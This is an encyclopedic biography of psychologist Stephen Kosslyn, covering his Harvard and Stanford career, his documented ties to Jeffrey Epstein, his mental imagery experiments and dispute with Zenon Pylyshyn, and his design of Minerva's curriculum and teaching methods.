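# Stephen Kosslyn: his career in psychology, university founding and writing on AI

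## Training and posts at Harvard and Stanford

Stephen M. Kosslyn (born 1948) is an American psychologist who mainly studies mental imagery, or seeing something in the mind when it is not before the eyes. He spent most of his academic career at Harvard University, where he chaired the psychology department and then served as dean of social science. He directed a research center at Stanford University from 2011 to 2013, then left to become founding dean of Minerva, a new university in San Francisco. Later he started an online college and a company that supplies AI software to educational companies, and he has written two books on learning with AI. By 2010 he had published more than 300 scientific papers and written or edited 28 books, according to the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson. His page on Harvard's psychology department site, *Stephen M Kosslyn*, lists him as professor emeritus.

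### From computer models to the brain

Kosslyn received his bachelor's degree in psychology from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1970. He began graduate work at Stanford the same year and finished his doctorate in 1974. He trained in cognitive psychology, the experimental study of processes such as memory, perception and reasoning. Psychologists can't observe these processes directly, so they infer them from things they can measure, very often the time a person takes to answer a question. According to a biography on Edge, a website that publishes interviews with scientists, he originally trained in cognitive science, with a focus on the overlap between cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence. Cognitive scientists treat thinking as information processing, and many write their theories as computer programs, which lets them compare the programs' behavior with people's.

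His first project as a graduate student tested one such program. As Kosslyn recalled in *What Shape Are a German Shepherd's Ears?* (2002), an interview on the same site, much of the excitement in 1970 was about a model of memory that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian had published the year before. In their model, the mind stores each fact only once, at the highest level in a hierarchy of concepts where it applies. "Can sing" is stored with canaries, while "can eat" is stored further up, with animals, because it is also true of lizards and dogs. If so, people should take longer to say whether a canary can eat than whether it can sing, because they have to travel further through the network. People do take longer, but Kosslyn found that response time depended on how closely they associated the two terms, not on distance in the network.

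Two odd answers from people in that project led him to think about mental imagery. He was also taking a programming class, where one exercise was to write small routines that drew triangles and circles at different sizes and positions. He thought imagery might work in a similar way, and he later built computer simulations of it.

Kosslyn came to see the computer as a good tool for asking how a pattern of physical activity can stand for something, and how what it stands for can affect what the machine does next. But he thought it was a misleading model of the brain. An ordinary computer keeps its memory strictly apart from its processor, and the same string of bits may be a number, a letter or part of a picture, depending on how the processor interprets it. The brain, he said, "doesn't work like this at all". A working simulation could show that a theory of imagery was possible and fitted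 the data, but he needed evidence from brains to show that they work that way.

After Stanford, Kosslyn became an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, and in 1977 he joined Harvard as an associate professor. He left for short periods at Brandeis University and Johns Hopkins in the early 1980s and returned to Harvard in 1983, according to The Harvard Crimson. In his introduction to the 2002 interview, John Brockman traces Kosslyn's interest in the brain to Johns Hopkins, before Harvard. Kosslyn worked at Johns Hopkins twice, so the date is slightly uncertain, but he took up the subject early in either case.

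Kosslyn was moving into cognitive neuroscience, which explains mental abilities by the brain mechanisms that carry them out. He describes the field as conceiving of the mind as "what the brain does", but admits this is too glib, since the brain also controls breathing, which is not mental. He would rather say "what the cortex does". He co-founded the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. He also continued to use computation, and by his own count had published eight to ten papers using neural network models, which are programs made of many simple connected units, without a strict split between memory and processor. He hoped that psychology would eventually offer a continuous account from experience, through information processing and the brain, down to neurons and genes.

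### Harvard: search committees, chair and dean

When Kosslyn received tenure, most of the Harvard department was doing mathematical psychology, which describes behavior with equations, and none of his colleagues' interests overlapped with his. Over the years many of the senior professors retired or left, and he chaired several of the committees that searched for new ones. By Kosslyn's account, his committee hired Daniel Schacter, who studies memory, Patrick Cavanagh and Ken Nakayama, who study vision, and Alfonso Caramazza, who studies language and the brain. A later committee brought in Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, both known for their work on what infants and children understand. He tried to recruit Steven Pinker, his former graduate student, without success, though Pinker came in 2003. By 2002 the department was oriented towards cognitive neuroscience, but Kosslyn still thought it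 did too little computational work.

All of this happened before Kosslyn became chair in 2005, when he had influenced the department mostly through hiring. Science's *Modernizing an Academic Monastery*, a January 2012 news feature by Greg Miller, gives Pinker's judgment that the department "had been a backwater, coasting on its reputation" until Kosslyn began aggressively recruiting mid-career scientists in the 1990s. Pinker is hardly neutral, as a former student who later joined the department, and the other account is Kosslyn's own. The list of people hired is better evidence than either man's account.

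Carey told The Harvard Crimson that Kosslyn, as chair from 2005 to 2008, had "formalized and made structurally clear" collaborations that crossed the department's natural boundaries. In 2006 and 2007 he helped coordinate the Caucus of Chairs, an informal group of department heads that had gained influence in faculty politics while Lawrence Summers was Harvard's president.

In July 2008 he became dean of social science in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the second person to hold the post since Harvard created it in 2003. The division had ten departments and degree committees, plus 22 other programs, institutes, centers and museums. Until that spring, the divisional deans had mostly advised on new professorships, while Michael Smith, dean of the whole faculty, controlled the budget and made the final decisions. Smith then gave them budgetary power to authorize searches themselves. The financial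 crisis broke within months of Kosslyn's appointment, leaving much less to spend. Smith later praised him for new initiatives in spite of "significantly constrained resources", though this was in the announcement of Kosslyn's departure, and such announcements are rarely critical.

His work on teaching as dean looks, in hindsight, like the start of his second career. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard social sciences dean Kosslyn moves to Stanford center* credits him with starting an effort to understand which teaching practices work best and to spread them. When news came in August 2010 that he was leaving, he was still planning a summer institute that would immerse undergraduates in social science, like one Harvard already ran for science students. He had also led a symposium for faculty on the "hard problems" social scientists most need to solve, and hosted public conversations on current issues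 such as the recession.

### The Stanford center

In January 2011 Kosslyn became director of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in Palo Alto. While he was director he also held a professorship in psychology at Stanford, according to his publisher, Simon & Schuster. The Ford Foundation started the center in 1954 to give scholars a year free of teaching. It had no permanent faculty, students or laboratories. Fellows had private offices around courtyards and were expected to attend a daily lunch, which was meant to get them talking to one another. Thomas Kuhn wrote much of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* there.

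By the time he arrived, the model was in difficulty, and Science reported the reasons. Scholars could now collaborate over the internet, and many had spouses with careers, which made a year in Palo Alto harder to arrange. The center was attracting fewer well-known scholars. By 2008 the returns on its endowment barely covered its running costs, and the board let Stanford take over its finances and administration. Stanford merged the endowment into its own much larger fund just before the stock market crashed. Foundations that had contributed were losing interest in paying people to come for a few months and perhaps write a book, and Kosslyn said he did not blame them.

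His answer was to turn the center from private scholarship towards practical problems, partly because he thought donors would pay for that. He planned to do this mainly through what he called "impact networks", each with six to eight scholars, some resident and some from outside, working on one specific question at a cost of perhaps $200,000 a year. One network would have studied how to design software for elderly people, allowing for age-related changes in vision, memory and coordination. Another would have identified the daily grievances that cause the most mistrust between Israelis and Palestinians. He also wanted "center institutes", at about $300,000 a year each, in which a resident scholar would take on a broader subject and generate questions for later networks. His ideas for these institutes included an archive of war crimes and a center on how companies could use the personal data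 they collect to benefit the people who provided it.

These were proposals, and the money for them still had to be raised. He did start a series of panels across disciplines (one put two economists and a scholar of Chinese culture together to discuss whether culture can be quantified) and an annual summit, which was still running in late 2014. The larger reform is harder to credit to him. Social Science Space's *A Pioneering Behavioral Science Think Tank at the Crossroads* (2014) describes the center under Margaret Levi, the political scientist who became director early that year after an interim appointment. Levi too complained that it had become a "monastic, or hermetic" place, wanted teams working on problems in place of solitary fellows, and found the old model hard to sell to donors. The three working groups she was planning were on intimacy in later life, the future of work and the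 influence of émigrés, none of them from Kosslyn's list. Since she began with the same complaint he had, his roughly three years there had probably not changed the center very much.

### Epstein's funding and the visiting fellowship

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who cultivated scientists, was among the donors to Kosslyn's research at Harvard. Epstein was convicted in Florida in 2008 of soliciting a minor for prostitution, and he died in jail in 2019 while facing federal sex trafficking charges. Harvard's general counsel, Diane Lopez, then reviewed his ties to the university, and its president, Lawrence Bacow, made her findings public in May 2020 in *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein's Connections to Harvard*. Epstein had given Harvard about $9.2 million, including $200,000 to support Kosslyn's work between 1998 and 2002.

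In 2005 Kosslyn, as department chair, recommended Epstein for a visiting fellowship in psychology, a status meant for independent researchers. Lopez concluded that Epstein, who had no college degree, lacked the usual academic qualifications and was unqualified to pursue the course of study he proposed. Kosslyn did not disclose the gifts in the paperwork he submitted, although the application process included no question about conflicts of interest. The Harvard Crimson reported that an administrator in the graduate school advised against admitting Epstein, but the school admitted him. According to NTD, a news outlet that quoted the full report at length, Epstein proposed to study "social prosthetic systems", Kosslyn's term for people who extend one another's mental abilities, and Kosslyn has since conceded that Epstein was not qualified for the research. Epstein did very little of it. Harvard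 readmitted him for a second year, but he withdrew after his arrest in 2006. Lopez does not claim in her covering letter that Epstein got the fellowship because of the gifts. She recommended that Harvard require disclosure of such conflicts and an independent review of candidates who have them or who lack basic qualifications.

Documents released later show that Kosslyn and Epstein stayed in touch for years after Epstein's conviction. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that their emails from around the time of the conviction dealt with Epstein's public image and that Kosslyn helped draft material for reporters. The Stanford Review's *Epstein Sought to Establish Behavioral Engineering Institute at Stanford*, a student paper's article based on the Justice Department's January 2026 release, describes emails in which Epstein advised Kosslyn on getting the Stanford post. The emails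 also show that in January 2012, the month of the *Science* feature, Kosslyn was already calling his decision to take the job an "error", and that in February he told Epstein he was a finalist to lead another research organization. That August he arranged for Epstein to tour the center.

The article's headline claim is weaker. It rests mainly on a message in which Epstein told an acquaintance that he was looking at forming a "behavior engineering institute", and no such institute exists at Stanford. The Stanford Review also treats a February 2013 email from Kosslyn, about an "idea" he had discussed with investors, as a likely continuation of that plan, but the email may just as well have been about Minerva. Gazetteer SF's *How Jeffrey Epstein advised Minerva university's early leaders* reports that Kosslyn had asked Epstein for advice on building the new school a month earlier.

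Kosslyn has said that he did not know about the trafficking and would have kept away from Epstein if he had, according to The Harvard Crimson. This addresses the 2019 charges against Epstein but does not explain why Kosslyn stayed in contact with him after his 2008 conviction, which was public.

Harvard opened a new review of its affiliates' ties to Epstein in November 2025 and widened it in February 2026 to include donors, without giving a timeline, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Epstein Probe Widened*. In a June 17 letter asking Harvard for its records, Representative Jamie Raskin (2026) noted only two outcomes so far: the mathematician Martin Nowak was on leave, and Summers had resigned his professorship. Harvard had announced nothing about Kosslyn, who had left its faculty more than a decade earlier.

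## Mental imagery: the experiments and the dispute

Kosslyn's research on mental imagery grew out of two odd answers in his first project at Stanford. He asked people to judge whether statements were true, and two in a row said it was false that a flea can bite. One explained that he had "looked for" a mouth and couldn't find one, and the other had looked for teeth. Collins and Quillian's model, a network of stored facts, didn't account for this kind of looking. Kosslyn telephoned everyone he had already tested and asked whether they had tended to visualize, and about half said they had. Among those who had not, response time depended on how closely they associated the property with the animal. Among those who had, it depended on the size of the property, and association made no difference.

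This was old data, sorted by what people remembered doing, so Kosslyn designed an experiment that separated the size of a body part from how strongly people associate it with the animal. A mouse's back is larger than its whiskers, but people associate the whiskers more strongly with mice. When Kosslyn told people to visualize the mouse, they were faster to confirm that it has a back than that it has whiskers. When he told them to answer as fast as they could without visualizing, they were faster to confirm the whiskers. If people had only a list of facts to consult, ordered by strength of association, they should have confirmed the whiskers faster in both cases.

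Kosslyn also varied the size of the image itself. *On Retrieving Information from Visual Images*, a 1975 conference paper, describes how he asked people to imagine a rabbit next to an elephant or a fly. People took longer to find the rabbit's ears when it was beside the elephant, where it takes up little of the image. The result reversed when the fly was giant or the elephant tiny. In five other experiments, people imagined an object coming closer until it no longer fitted in view, then estimated how far away it was. They gave greater distances for larger objects, with correlations from .86 to .98 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation).

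Kosslyn took such results as evidence for depictive representations, in which distances in the representation stand for distances on the object. The alternative was that people store everything in propositional representations, which state facts and relations much as sentences do, without a spatial layout. The imagery debate is over whether mental images are depictive or only propositional. Kosslyn never held that all thought is depictive. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) accepted an old argument against that view: an image of John sitting could represent John, his head or his bent knees, and something other than an image has to determine which.

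### Scanning an imagined map

If a mental image preserves distances, people should take longer to shift their attention across a longer distance. Kosslyn's first test, in 1973, seemed to confirm this. People who imagined a drawing of a speedboat and focused on its motor took longer to find the anchor, at the far end, than the porthole in the middle. But they also passed more parts of the boat on the way to the anchor, so they might have been going through a memorized list of parts. People who had memorized verbal descriptions of the drawings also showed an effect of distance, which made this explanation more plausible.

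In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) separated the effect of distance from that of the number of parts. In one experiment, twelve students imagined three letters on a line about 20 centimeters long and scanned from one end to a named letter, passing zero, one or two other letters on the way. Each distance occurred equally often with each number of letters. Response times rose with distance and, independently, with the number of letters passed. But two of the students had noticed the effect of distance, and the experimenters worried that people might be adjusting their answers to please them.

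Kosslyn and his colleagues hoped that students would be less likely to guess the hypothesis if the task used a map. They drew a fictional island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass, placed so that the 21 distances between pairs all differed by at least half a centimeter. Eleven students practiced until they could draw every location to within 0.64 centimeters. They then pictured the map, focused on a named object and heard another word a few seconds later. If the word named something on the island, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line, as fast as they could while still seeing it, and pressed a button when it arrived. The correlation between distance and average response time was .97. None of the students reported suspecting the hypothesis.

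Another eleven students learned the same map and focused on the same objects, but only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second object was on the island. For them the correlation was .09. Kosslyn and his co-authors concluded that distance matters only when people consult the image. A further group zoomed in on the first object until the rest of the island was out of view. The experimenters expected the distance effect to disappear, but it remained (the correlation was .89), even though the instructions had not mentioned a flying speck.

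In the last experiment, which used simple drawings of faces, people took longer to scan from mouth to eyes when they imagined the face larger, as predicted. But the increase did not match what Kosslyn and colleagues calculated for a face of twice the length or twice the area. Only an average of the two calculations fitted, and they tried it after the others had failed.

### The computer model

Kosslyn's theory started from the metaphor that a mental image is related to memory as a picture on a cathode-ray tube screen is related to the program that draws it. He did not mean that there are pictures in the head. In his 1975 paper, he wrote that an imagined triangle need not correspond to anything triangular in the brain. With Steven Shwartz, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins, he turned the metaphor into a working program, which they described in *A Simulation of Visual Imagery* (1977).

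In the program, the image that a person experiences is a pattern of filled cells in a grid. The grid has limited resolution, is sharpest at the center and fades towards the edges, and its contents decay unless the program refreshes them. Long-term memory contains two kinds of file. One records how an object looks, as a list of points, each defined by its distance and angle from an origin. The other lists facts in propositional form, such as which parts the object has and where they attach. The model therefore uses propositional representations as well as depictive ones.

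To imagine a chair in detail, the program first plots its general shape from the stored points. It then looks up facts about chairs and finds that they have cushions, which lie flush on the seat. A procedure called FIND searches the grid for the pattern of points that makes up the seat, PUT works out the cushion's size and position, and PICTURE plots it there. The program also uses FIND to interpret an image. To check whether the chair has arms, it searches the grid for them, zooming in or out if the image is the wrong size. In a small image the details blur together, which is how the model accounts for the rabbit beside the elephant. To scan, the program slides the image across the grid in small steps until the relevant part is under the sharp center, so longer distances take more steps.

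It is not very surprising that a program reproduces results its designers already knew, so the consequences they had not planned were better evidence. They recorded points by distance and angle to make it easy to draw an object at any size or position, but the same format also let the program draw an object tilted from the start. Early data suggested that people can do this too. The model also implied that people should take longer to rotate a larger image, since more cells have to change at each step, and in 1979 the data on this also looked promising.

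At that time Kosslyn and colleagues thought a psychological theory should specify what information the brain can store and what operations it can perform. They thought a theory could do this without referring directly to the brain, just as one can describe a program without discussing the hardware. Kosslyn later turned to the brain for evidence, but he still thought computation was the right language for describing the mind. Since the brain is not built like an ordinary computer, he wanted a computational language designed for it.

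Kosslyn proposed that the brain represents spatial relations both as categories, such as "left of", which help people recognize objects, and as exact distances and directions, which they need for reaching and walking. His laboratory found that the left hemisphere was better with categories and the right with exact distances. When he built neural networks to do both jobs, they performed better if he split them into two streams.

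The imagery model had few followers. By Kosslyn's account, his 1980 book on it had almost no impact in America, and one of his former professors at Stanford told him it was too detailed. A 1977 paper he wrote with James Pomerantz, defending the idea of mental images against its main critic, did better and was later the subject of *This Week's Citation Classic*, a column on heavily cited papers.

### Pylyshyn's objections

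That critic was Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist at the University of Western Ontario and later at Rutgers, who had published his first attack in 1973. According to Kosslyn, Pylyshyn's view is that the experience of an image is like the heat from a light bulb when someone is reading, which is present but plays no part in the reading. But in a commentary printed with the 1979 paper by Kosslyn and colleagues, Pylyshyn called it absurd to attribute to him the belief that images are "epiphenomenal", or by-products with no effects. His objection was that Kosslyn's particular theory of images was false.

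He pointed out that crossing a greater distance on a real screen takes longer because distance equals speed multiplied by time. No such law applies to representations of distance. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't take longer to get from one number to another when the numbers stand for places further apart. The metaphor therefore explains the scanning times only if there is a real screen, and Kosslyn said there was none. Images in the program move in small steps because the programmers designed them to. They had sensible reasons, such as letting the program check its progress and avoid overshooting, but the brain doesn't necessarily work the same way.

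Pylyshyn attributed the response times to tacit knowledge, which people can use without putting it into words. He distinguished between using an image to answer a question and imagining watching something happen. Anyone who imagines a speck flying across an island knows that a longer flight takes more time, and would be doing the task wrong if the imagined flight didn't take longer. The response times would then reflect what people know about movement and seeing, and would not be evidence about the format of the image.

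Pylyshyn also thought people could change the scanning effect at will, which they should not be able to do if it reflects a fixed property of the mind. People can imagine lights coming on all over a map at once, or jump from one place to another without crossing the space between. Pylyshyn's encyclopedia entry *Mental Imagery* reports that the effect disappeared in his 1981 experiments when he did not invite people to imagine scanning.

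In 1979 Kosslyn's group mostly answered a simpler objection, that people guess what the experimenter wants and provide it. The psychologists Richman, Mitchell and Reznick had asked people to imagine a map with two equally long roads, one with a sign reading 20 miles and the other 80. People took longer to scan the road marked 80. Kosslyn's group replied that people can obviously alter their response times, but this doesn't show that they do so in ordinary scanning experiments. They described such an experiment to 26 people and suggested that objects close together might be hard to see distinctly. The 26 predicted slower responses for short distances, the opposite of what happens. In the real experiments, people who had noticed that distance and time were involved showed no stronger effect than the others.

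These are good answers to the charge that participants were trying to please the experimenter. Pylyshyn called them irrelevant to his own point, and he was right, because people can use what they know about seeing without trying to please anyone. The same problem affects Kosslyn's conclusion that the control group with the correlation of .09 had not consulted their images. Nobody had asked these students to imagine a journey or to "see" the second object, so Pylyshyn's account predicts the same result.

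A study by Spoehr and Williams is harder for him to explain. They asked people whether three landmarks on an imagined map lay on a straight line, without mentioning scanning, and response times still increased with distance. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later found that how fast people scanned mental images correlated highly with how fast they scanned things they could see. Shared representations would produce this correlation, but so would a good imitation of looking. Ulric Neisser, another commentator in 1979, doubted that such timings had much to do with vision, because similar patterns appear when people recall the steps of a mathematical proof.

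The psychologist John Anderson had argued in 1978 that response times could never settle the dispute, because for any depictive theory one can construct a propositional theory that makes the same predictions. Kosslyn's group dismissed this argument, saying such a theory would be needlessly complicated. But Anderson had made an exception for decisive physiological data, the kind of evidence Kosslyn went on to collect.

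### Evidence from the visual cortex

Area 17, at the back of the brain, is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. It is organized as a map, with neighboring points in the visual field activating neighboring points on the cortex. If imagining an object produced the corresponding pattern there, Kosslyn would have something much closer to a real screen, with real distances on it. In 2002 he reported that it often does, even when people's eyes are closed. The activity follows one line on the cortex when people imagine something vertical and another when they imagine something horizontal, and it changes with the size of the imagined object.

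Such activity could still be a by-product. In 1999 Kosslyn and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested this. People memorized sets of stripes, then visualized them with their eyes closed and compared them, for example by length. Positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow in the brain, showed that area 17 was active during the task. The researchers also applied repeated magnetic pulses to the back of the head before the same task to disrupt the area briefly. People then did worse than after a sham treatment, both when visualizing the stripes and when looking at real ones. This is probably the strongest result on Kosslyn's side, because it suggests that the visual cortex contributes to imagery rather than merely being active during it. It is weaker evidence about format, since disrupting an area does not show how it represents anything.

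Other laboratories had often failed to find activity in the early visual cortex during imagery. In 2003 Kosslyn and William Thompson reviewed the conflicting studies and found that researchers were more likely to detect activity when the task required fine detail, when it concerned shapes rather than locations, and when their brain-scanning method was sensitive. This explanation is reasonable, though they worked it out afterwards from studies that differed in many ways. Mentally scanning an island mostly involves locations, and Kosslyn thinks people can do it with the parietal lobes, higher up in the brain. The evidence from area 17 therefore does little to support his interpretation of the mental scanning experiments.

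Pylyshyn (2002) complained in *Mental imagery* that nearly everyone who studied imagery still held the picture view. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge was not a complete explanation, "if it is an explanation at all", and that it was unclear what sort of theory Pylyshyn was advocating. They had a point, because saying that people simulate what they would see leaves open how they do it and what kind of representation they use.

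But Pylyshyn also had specific objections to the brain evidence. Even if vision and imagery share a brain area, both might use propositional representations. The pattern on the cortex is flat and covers a narrow field of view, while people can imagine a three-dimensional room all around them. People also find it hard to see anything new in an image. He invited readers to imagine two identical parallelograms, one directly below the other, with lines joining the matching corners, and then to draw the figure and compare it with what they had imagined. Some patients lose much of their vision but still have normal imagery. Blind people, he said, produce virtually all the experimental results that his opponents rely on.

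Kosslyn replied in 2003 that the depictive representation is only one part of a larger system. The parietal lobes add depth and location, and images are hard to reinterpret because they fade quickly. People blind from birth have spatial images, but they don't seem to know that an object fills less of the view as it gets further away. These points are all plausible, but each addition makes the theory depend less on the map in area 17, and Pylyshyn could fairly complain that the theory was becoming difficult to refute.

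By then Kosslyn wanted to move on to the question of what images are good for. His laboratory had found that imagery and perception share about two-thirds of their brain areas, so he suspected that an imagined object could affect the mind and body much as a real one does. He pointed to studies in which people improved at a sport by imagining the movements. He was also testing whether imagining a win or a loss could change men's testosterone levels, and with them their spatial abilities. He doubted that imagery would have large effects on health.

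### The 2015 paper and people without imagery

Kosslyn subtitled a 1994 book *The Resolution of the Imagery Debate*, and in 2015 he and Joel Pearson, an Australian neuroscientist, subtitled a paper *Ending the Imagery Debate*. They argued that people can use depictive representations as well as propositional ones, and that researchers should therefore go on to describe all the formats the mind uses. Part of the evidence came from experiments that show each eye a different pattern, so that people see one pattern at a time. People who imagine one of the patterns beforehand are more likely to see that one first. Tacit knowledge is a poor explanation for this, since few people would know what result to imitate. Still, the conclusion that some representations are depictive is modest, and it does not establish that people scanned the island by moving across one.

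More recent work has focused on aphantasia, the absence or extreme weakness of conscious visual imagery. According to Cermeño Aínsa (2026), in *Pensar sin imágenes* ("Thinking without images"), between 1 and 4 percent of people have it, depending on the questionnaire and the cutoff. He cites a 2024 review in which people with aphantasia performed normally on tasks that involved remembering locations, mentally rotating objects or planning a series of moves. He considers this a particular challenge to theories like Kosslyn's, because psychologists had long assumed that such tasks depend on images.

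The challenge is limited. If people can do these tasks without images, then images are not necessary for the tasks, but other people may still use them. In Kosslyn's first project, in 1970, about half of the people answered his questions without visualizing. Pearson has also raised the possibility that people who report no images have unconscious depictive representations. Many people with aphantasia still have visual dreams, so they may lack only the ability to produce images at will.

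Kosslyn once suggested that Pylyshyn rejected mental images because he was one of the few people who don't experience them, though Kosslyn admitted this was speculation. According to Cermeño Aínsa, philosophers and psychologists now argue more about what an image is than about its format. Nanay (2025) treats imagery as a form of attention directed at perceptual representations. Phillips (2026) suggests that images may be conscious by-products of processes that are not themselves imagery, a view close to the one Pylyshyn denied holding in 1979.

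## Minerva and Foundry College: building colleges on the science of learning

Kosslyn was already looking for a way out of the Stanford center in early 2012, a year before Minerva announced that he would be its founding dean. In public he gave a more positive reason for the move, calling it a "dream opportunity" to design a university around what psychologists know about learning, without the constraints most universities face (Wan, *Minerva Project Wins Leading Stanford Scholar*, 2013). One constraint was the freedom professors have in their own classrooms. When the journalist Graeme Wood asked whether he had tried to apply psychology to teaching at Harvard and Stanford, Kosslyn said his colleagues would most likely have ignored him, because "the classroom time is theirs, and it is sacrosanct". Wood observed in *The Future of College?* (2014) that at Minerva, Kosslyn could tell people how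 to teach and require them to do it.

### Nelson's plan and Kosslyn's part

Minerva's founder was Ben Nelson, a former executive at the online photo service Snapfish, who began planning it in 2010. As an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania, he had found his courses a random collection of information, and he wanted a university where everyone followed a planned curriculum in how to think. In 2012 he raised $25 million from Benchmark Capital, a venture capital firm. He planned to save money by having almost no buildings except dormitories, to refuse federal funding, and to recruit most students from outside the United States. Students would move between cities around the world during their four years.

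Minerva Project (2013), the company behind the university, already had much of the academic outline when it announced Kosslyn's appointment, promising four common first-year courses and live online seminars. Kosslyn had been working for the company on contract for a few months, so some of this may have been his idea. As dean, he hired the heads of the colleges within the university, oversaw the curriculum and set the teaching method, after spending much of his first year reading research on learning. Minerva started teaching in 2014, with 33 students.

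### Thinking skills and how Minerva grades them

Kosslyn and Nelson described the design in a book they edited, *Building the Intentional University* (2017). All first-year students take the same four courses, which concentrate on thinking skills. Minerva expects them to learn introductory subject matter on their own, from free online material. The skills fall under four headings: thinking critically, thinking creatively, communicating effectively and interacting effectively. These are too broad to teach or grade directly, so Minerva divided them into more than 100 narrower objectives, such as identifying and correcting logical fallacies. It later cut the list to just under 80.

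Kosslyn framed these objectives as pairs of a condition and an action, an idea he took from computer models of problem solving. His example in *Minding Education* was getting an umbrella (the action) when it rains (the condition). He called an objective a "habit of mind" if people can learn to recognize the condition automatically but the action stays difficult. Adjusting what you say to your audience is one, since it is easy to notice that you are communicating but hard to know what to change. With a "foundational concept," the action is usually easy to learn but the condition is hard to recognize. Students can easily learn to carry out a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, but knowing when to use one is harder. The distinction showed teachers which half of each objective needed more work.

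One of the objectives is self-awareness, which Minerva defines as monitoring your strengths and weaknesses and correcting habits that impair your performance. First-year students learn techniques such as questioning themselves and keeping a reflective journal, and they discuss what happens when people in daily life or government fail to examine their own thinking. In assignments, they explain how they checked their understanding of the course. In a later psychology course, they try to change one of their own health habits and plan for whatever might derail the attempt. In a finance course, they work in groups on a case study of a merger and assess their own contributions. Before the final-year project, they compare their abilities with what the project would require and often change its scope as a result.

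Students mark the places in their work where they used an objective and add two or three sentences explaining how. Instructors then give a score from 1 to 5. For self-awareness, a 1 means a seriously flawed self-assessment, a 3 means accurate use of known strategies, and a 5 requires something new, such as a strategy the student devised. Students can see all their scores and a running average for each objective, across courses and years.

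The purpose of this system is transfer, which means using what was learned in one setting in another. It produces some evidence of transfer, but in the examples above the assignment tells students to reflect on their abilities. Kosslyn says transfer depends critically on knowing when something you have learned is relevant, and a prompt largely removes that difficulty. The scores are also hard to interpret. Among students who graduated in 2020 and 2021, average scores for self-awareness showed no clear trend over four years. The students may have improved while the assignments became harder, and Minerva revised its scoring guides during those years. Minerva's staff have acknowledged that without a control group they can't tell how much of any growth is due to the curriculum.

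### The seminars

Students live together but take their classes online, in live seminars of at most 19 people. Wood joined a trial class on inductive reasoning, for which he had read an article about the collapse of cod stocks in the North Atlantic. The instructor, the physicist Eric Bonabeau, asked which of four interpretations of the article was most accurate. Everyone had to answer within seconds, and Bonabeau displayed the answers so he could call on people to defend them. He then divided the class into two groups, one arguing that overfishing had caused the collapse and the other that something else had. When he pressed a button, each group could see only its own members and a shared board for notes. Wood found the 45 minutes exhausting because he could never let his attention wander, and he judged the method "good, but fascistic".

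Minerva bans lectures, which Kosslyn likes to describe as a great way to teach but a terrible way to learn. Its classes use active learning, or what he calls "learning by using", in which students apply the material to a goal, as in a debate or a problem, rather than only taking it in. Minerva's stricter version, "fully active learning", requires every student to be engaged for at least 75 percent of the class. Many university seminars would fail this standard, because while one person speaks in a discussion, the others may be doing nothing. Minerva's class designers therefore ask of each activity, "What is everybody else doing?" As often as possible, they include an "engagement prompt", which tells students what to do while someone else is talking. Instructors may speak for only five minutes at a time, according to Citizens & Scholars' *Rethinking Higher Ed Through Cognitive Science* (2018),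 an interview by a foundation that once gave Kosslyn a fellowship.

All instructors of a course work from the same detailed lesson plans, a practice Minerva adapted from Harvard Business School. They meet weekly to revise the plans, and Minerva records every class so that senior colleagues can review it. Even so, many instructors went back to teaching the way they had been taught. *Minerva* (Cannon and Kosslyn, 2024), an article Kosslyn wrote with the university's founding president, Teri Cannon, describes one who kept lecturing and telling personal anecdotes despite numerous discussions and tutorials. He resigned in the middle of a term, and the head of one of the colleges had to finish his course. Minerva responded by changing how it hired and trained its faculty. Many students also disliked active learning at first and doubted that it worked, though Cannon and Kosslyn say the students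 adapted within a few weeks.

### The learning principles and their evidence

Kosslyn organized the research on learning into 16 principles under two maxims, "Think it through" and "Make and use associations". Other psychologists have divided much the same research into nine principles or 25. Minerva Project's *Unlearning to Learn* (2025), which reprints parts of the 2017 book, lists seven principles under the first maxim, including deep processing, mixing different types of problem, and deliberate practice, which means using feedback to correct specific mistakes. The nine under the second include spreading study over time and building on what the learner already knows. One principle, "dual coding", is that people remember material better when they store it both verbally and visually. This is close to Kosslyn's earlier research, and he cites his 1994 book on imagery to support it.

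According to the principle of deep processing, people are more likely to remember something if they have thought about it in detail, even if they weren't trying to memorize it. Kosslyn often cites a 1972 paper on this by the psychologists Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart. *Active Learning Online*, his short 2020 guide for teachers, also uses an experiment from that year by Gordon Bower, Kosslyn's former adviser at Stanford. Bower gave people pairs of words to remember. Those who visualized the two things interacting recalled twice as much as those who tried to memorize the pairs.

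The 2017 book's discussion of associations relies on a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon. They read random digits to an undergraduate, one per second, and lengthened the list each time he repeated it correctly. He failed at eight digits on the first day. After practicing at least three times a week for about a year and a half, he could repeat 79. He was a long-distance runner and had learned to group the digits by treating them as times for parts of a race. The result comes from one person, though, and race times would not have helped him much with a list of words.

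Both experiments measure recall, but Minerva is mainly trying to produce transfer. Kosslyn had broader evidence for replacing lectures. In 2014 Scott Freeman and colleagues combined 225 studies that compared lectures with active learning in science, engineering and mathematics. Carnegie Mellon University, in its advice to teachers, reports that active learning reduced failures and withdrawals by 12 percentage points. The benefit extended to classes of more than 100 students. These studies are good evidence for active learning in general, but they didn't test Minerva's particular combination of principles or its 75 percent rule. In 2018 Kosslyn proposed testing these by teaching some groups differently and comparing the outcomes.

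Cannon and Kosslyn also found some of the principles easier to use than others. Deep processing was easy to build into a class exercise, but deliberate practice was harder because an instructor may have to spot a mistake that only one student is making, respond immediately and help that student improve while everyone else waits.

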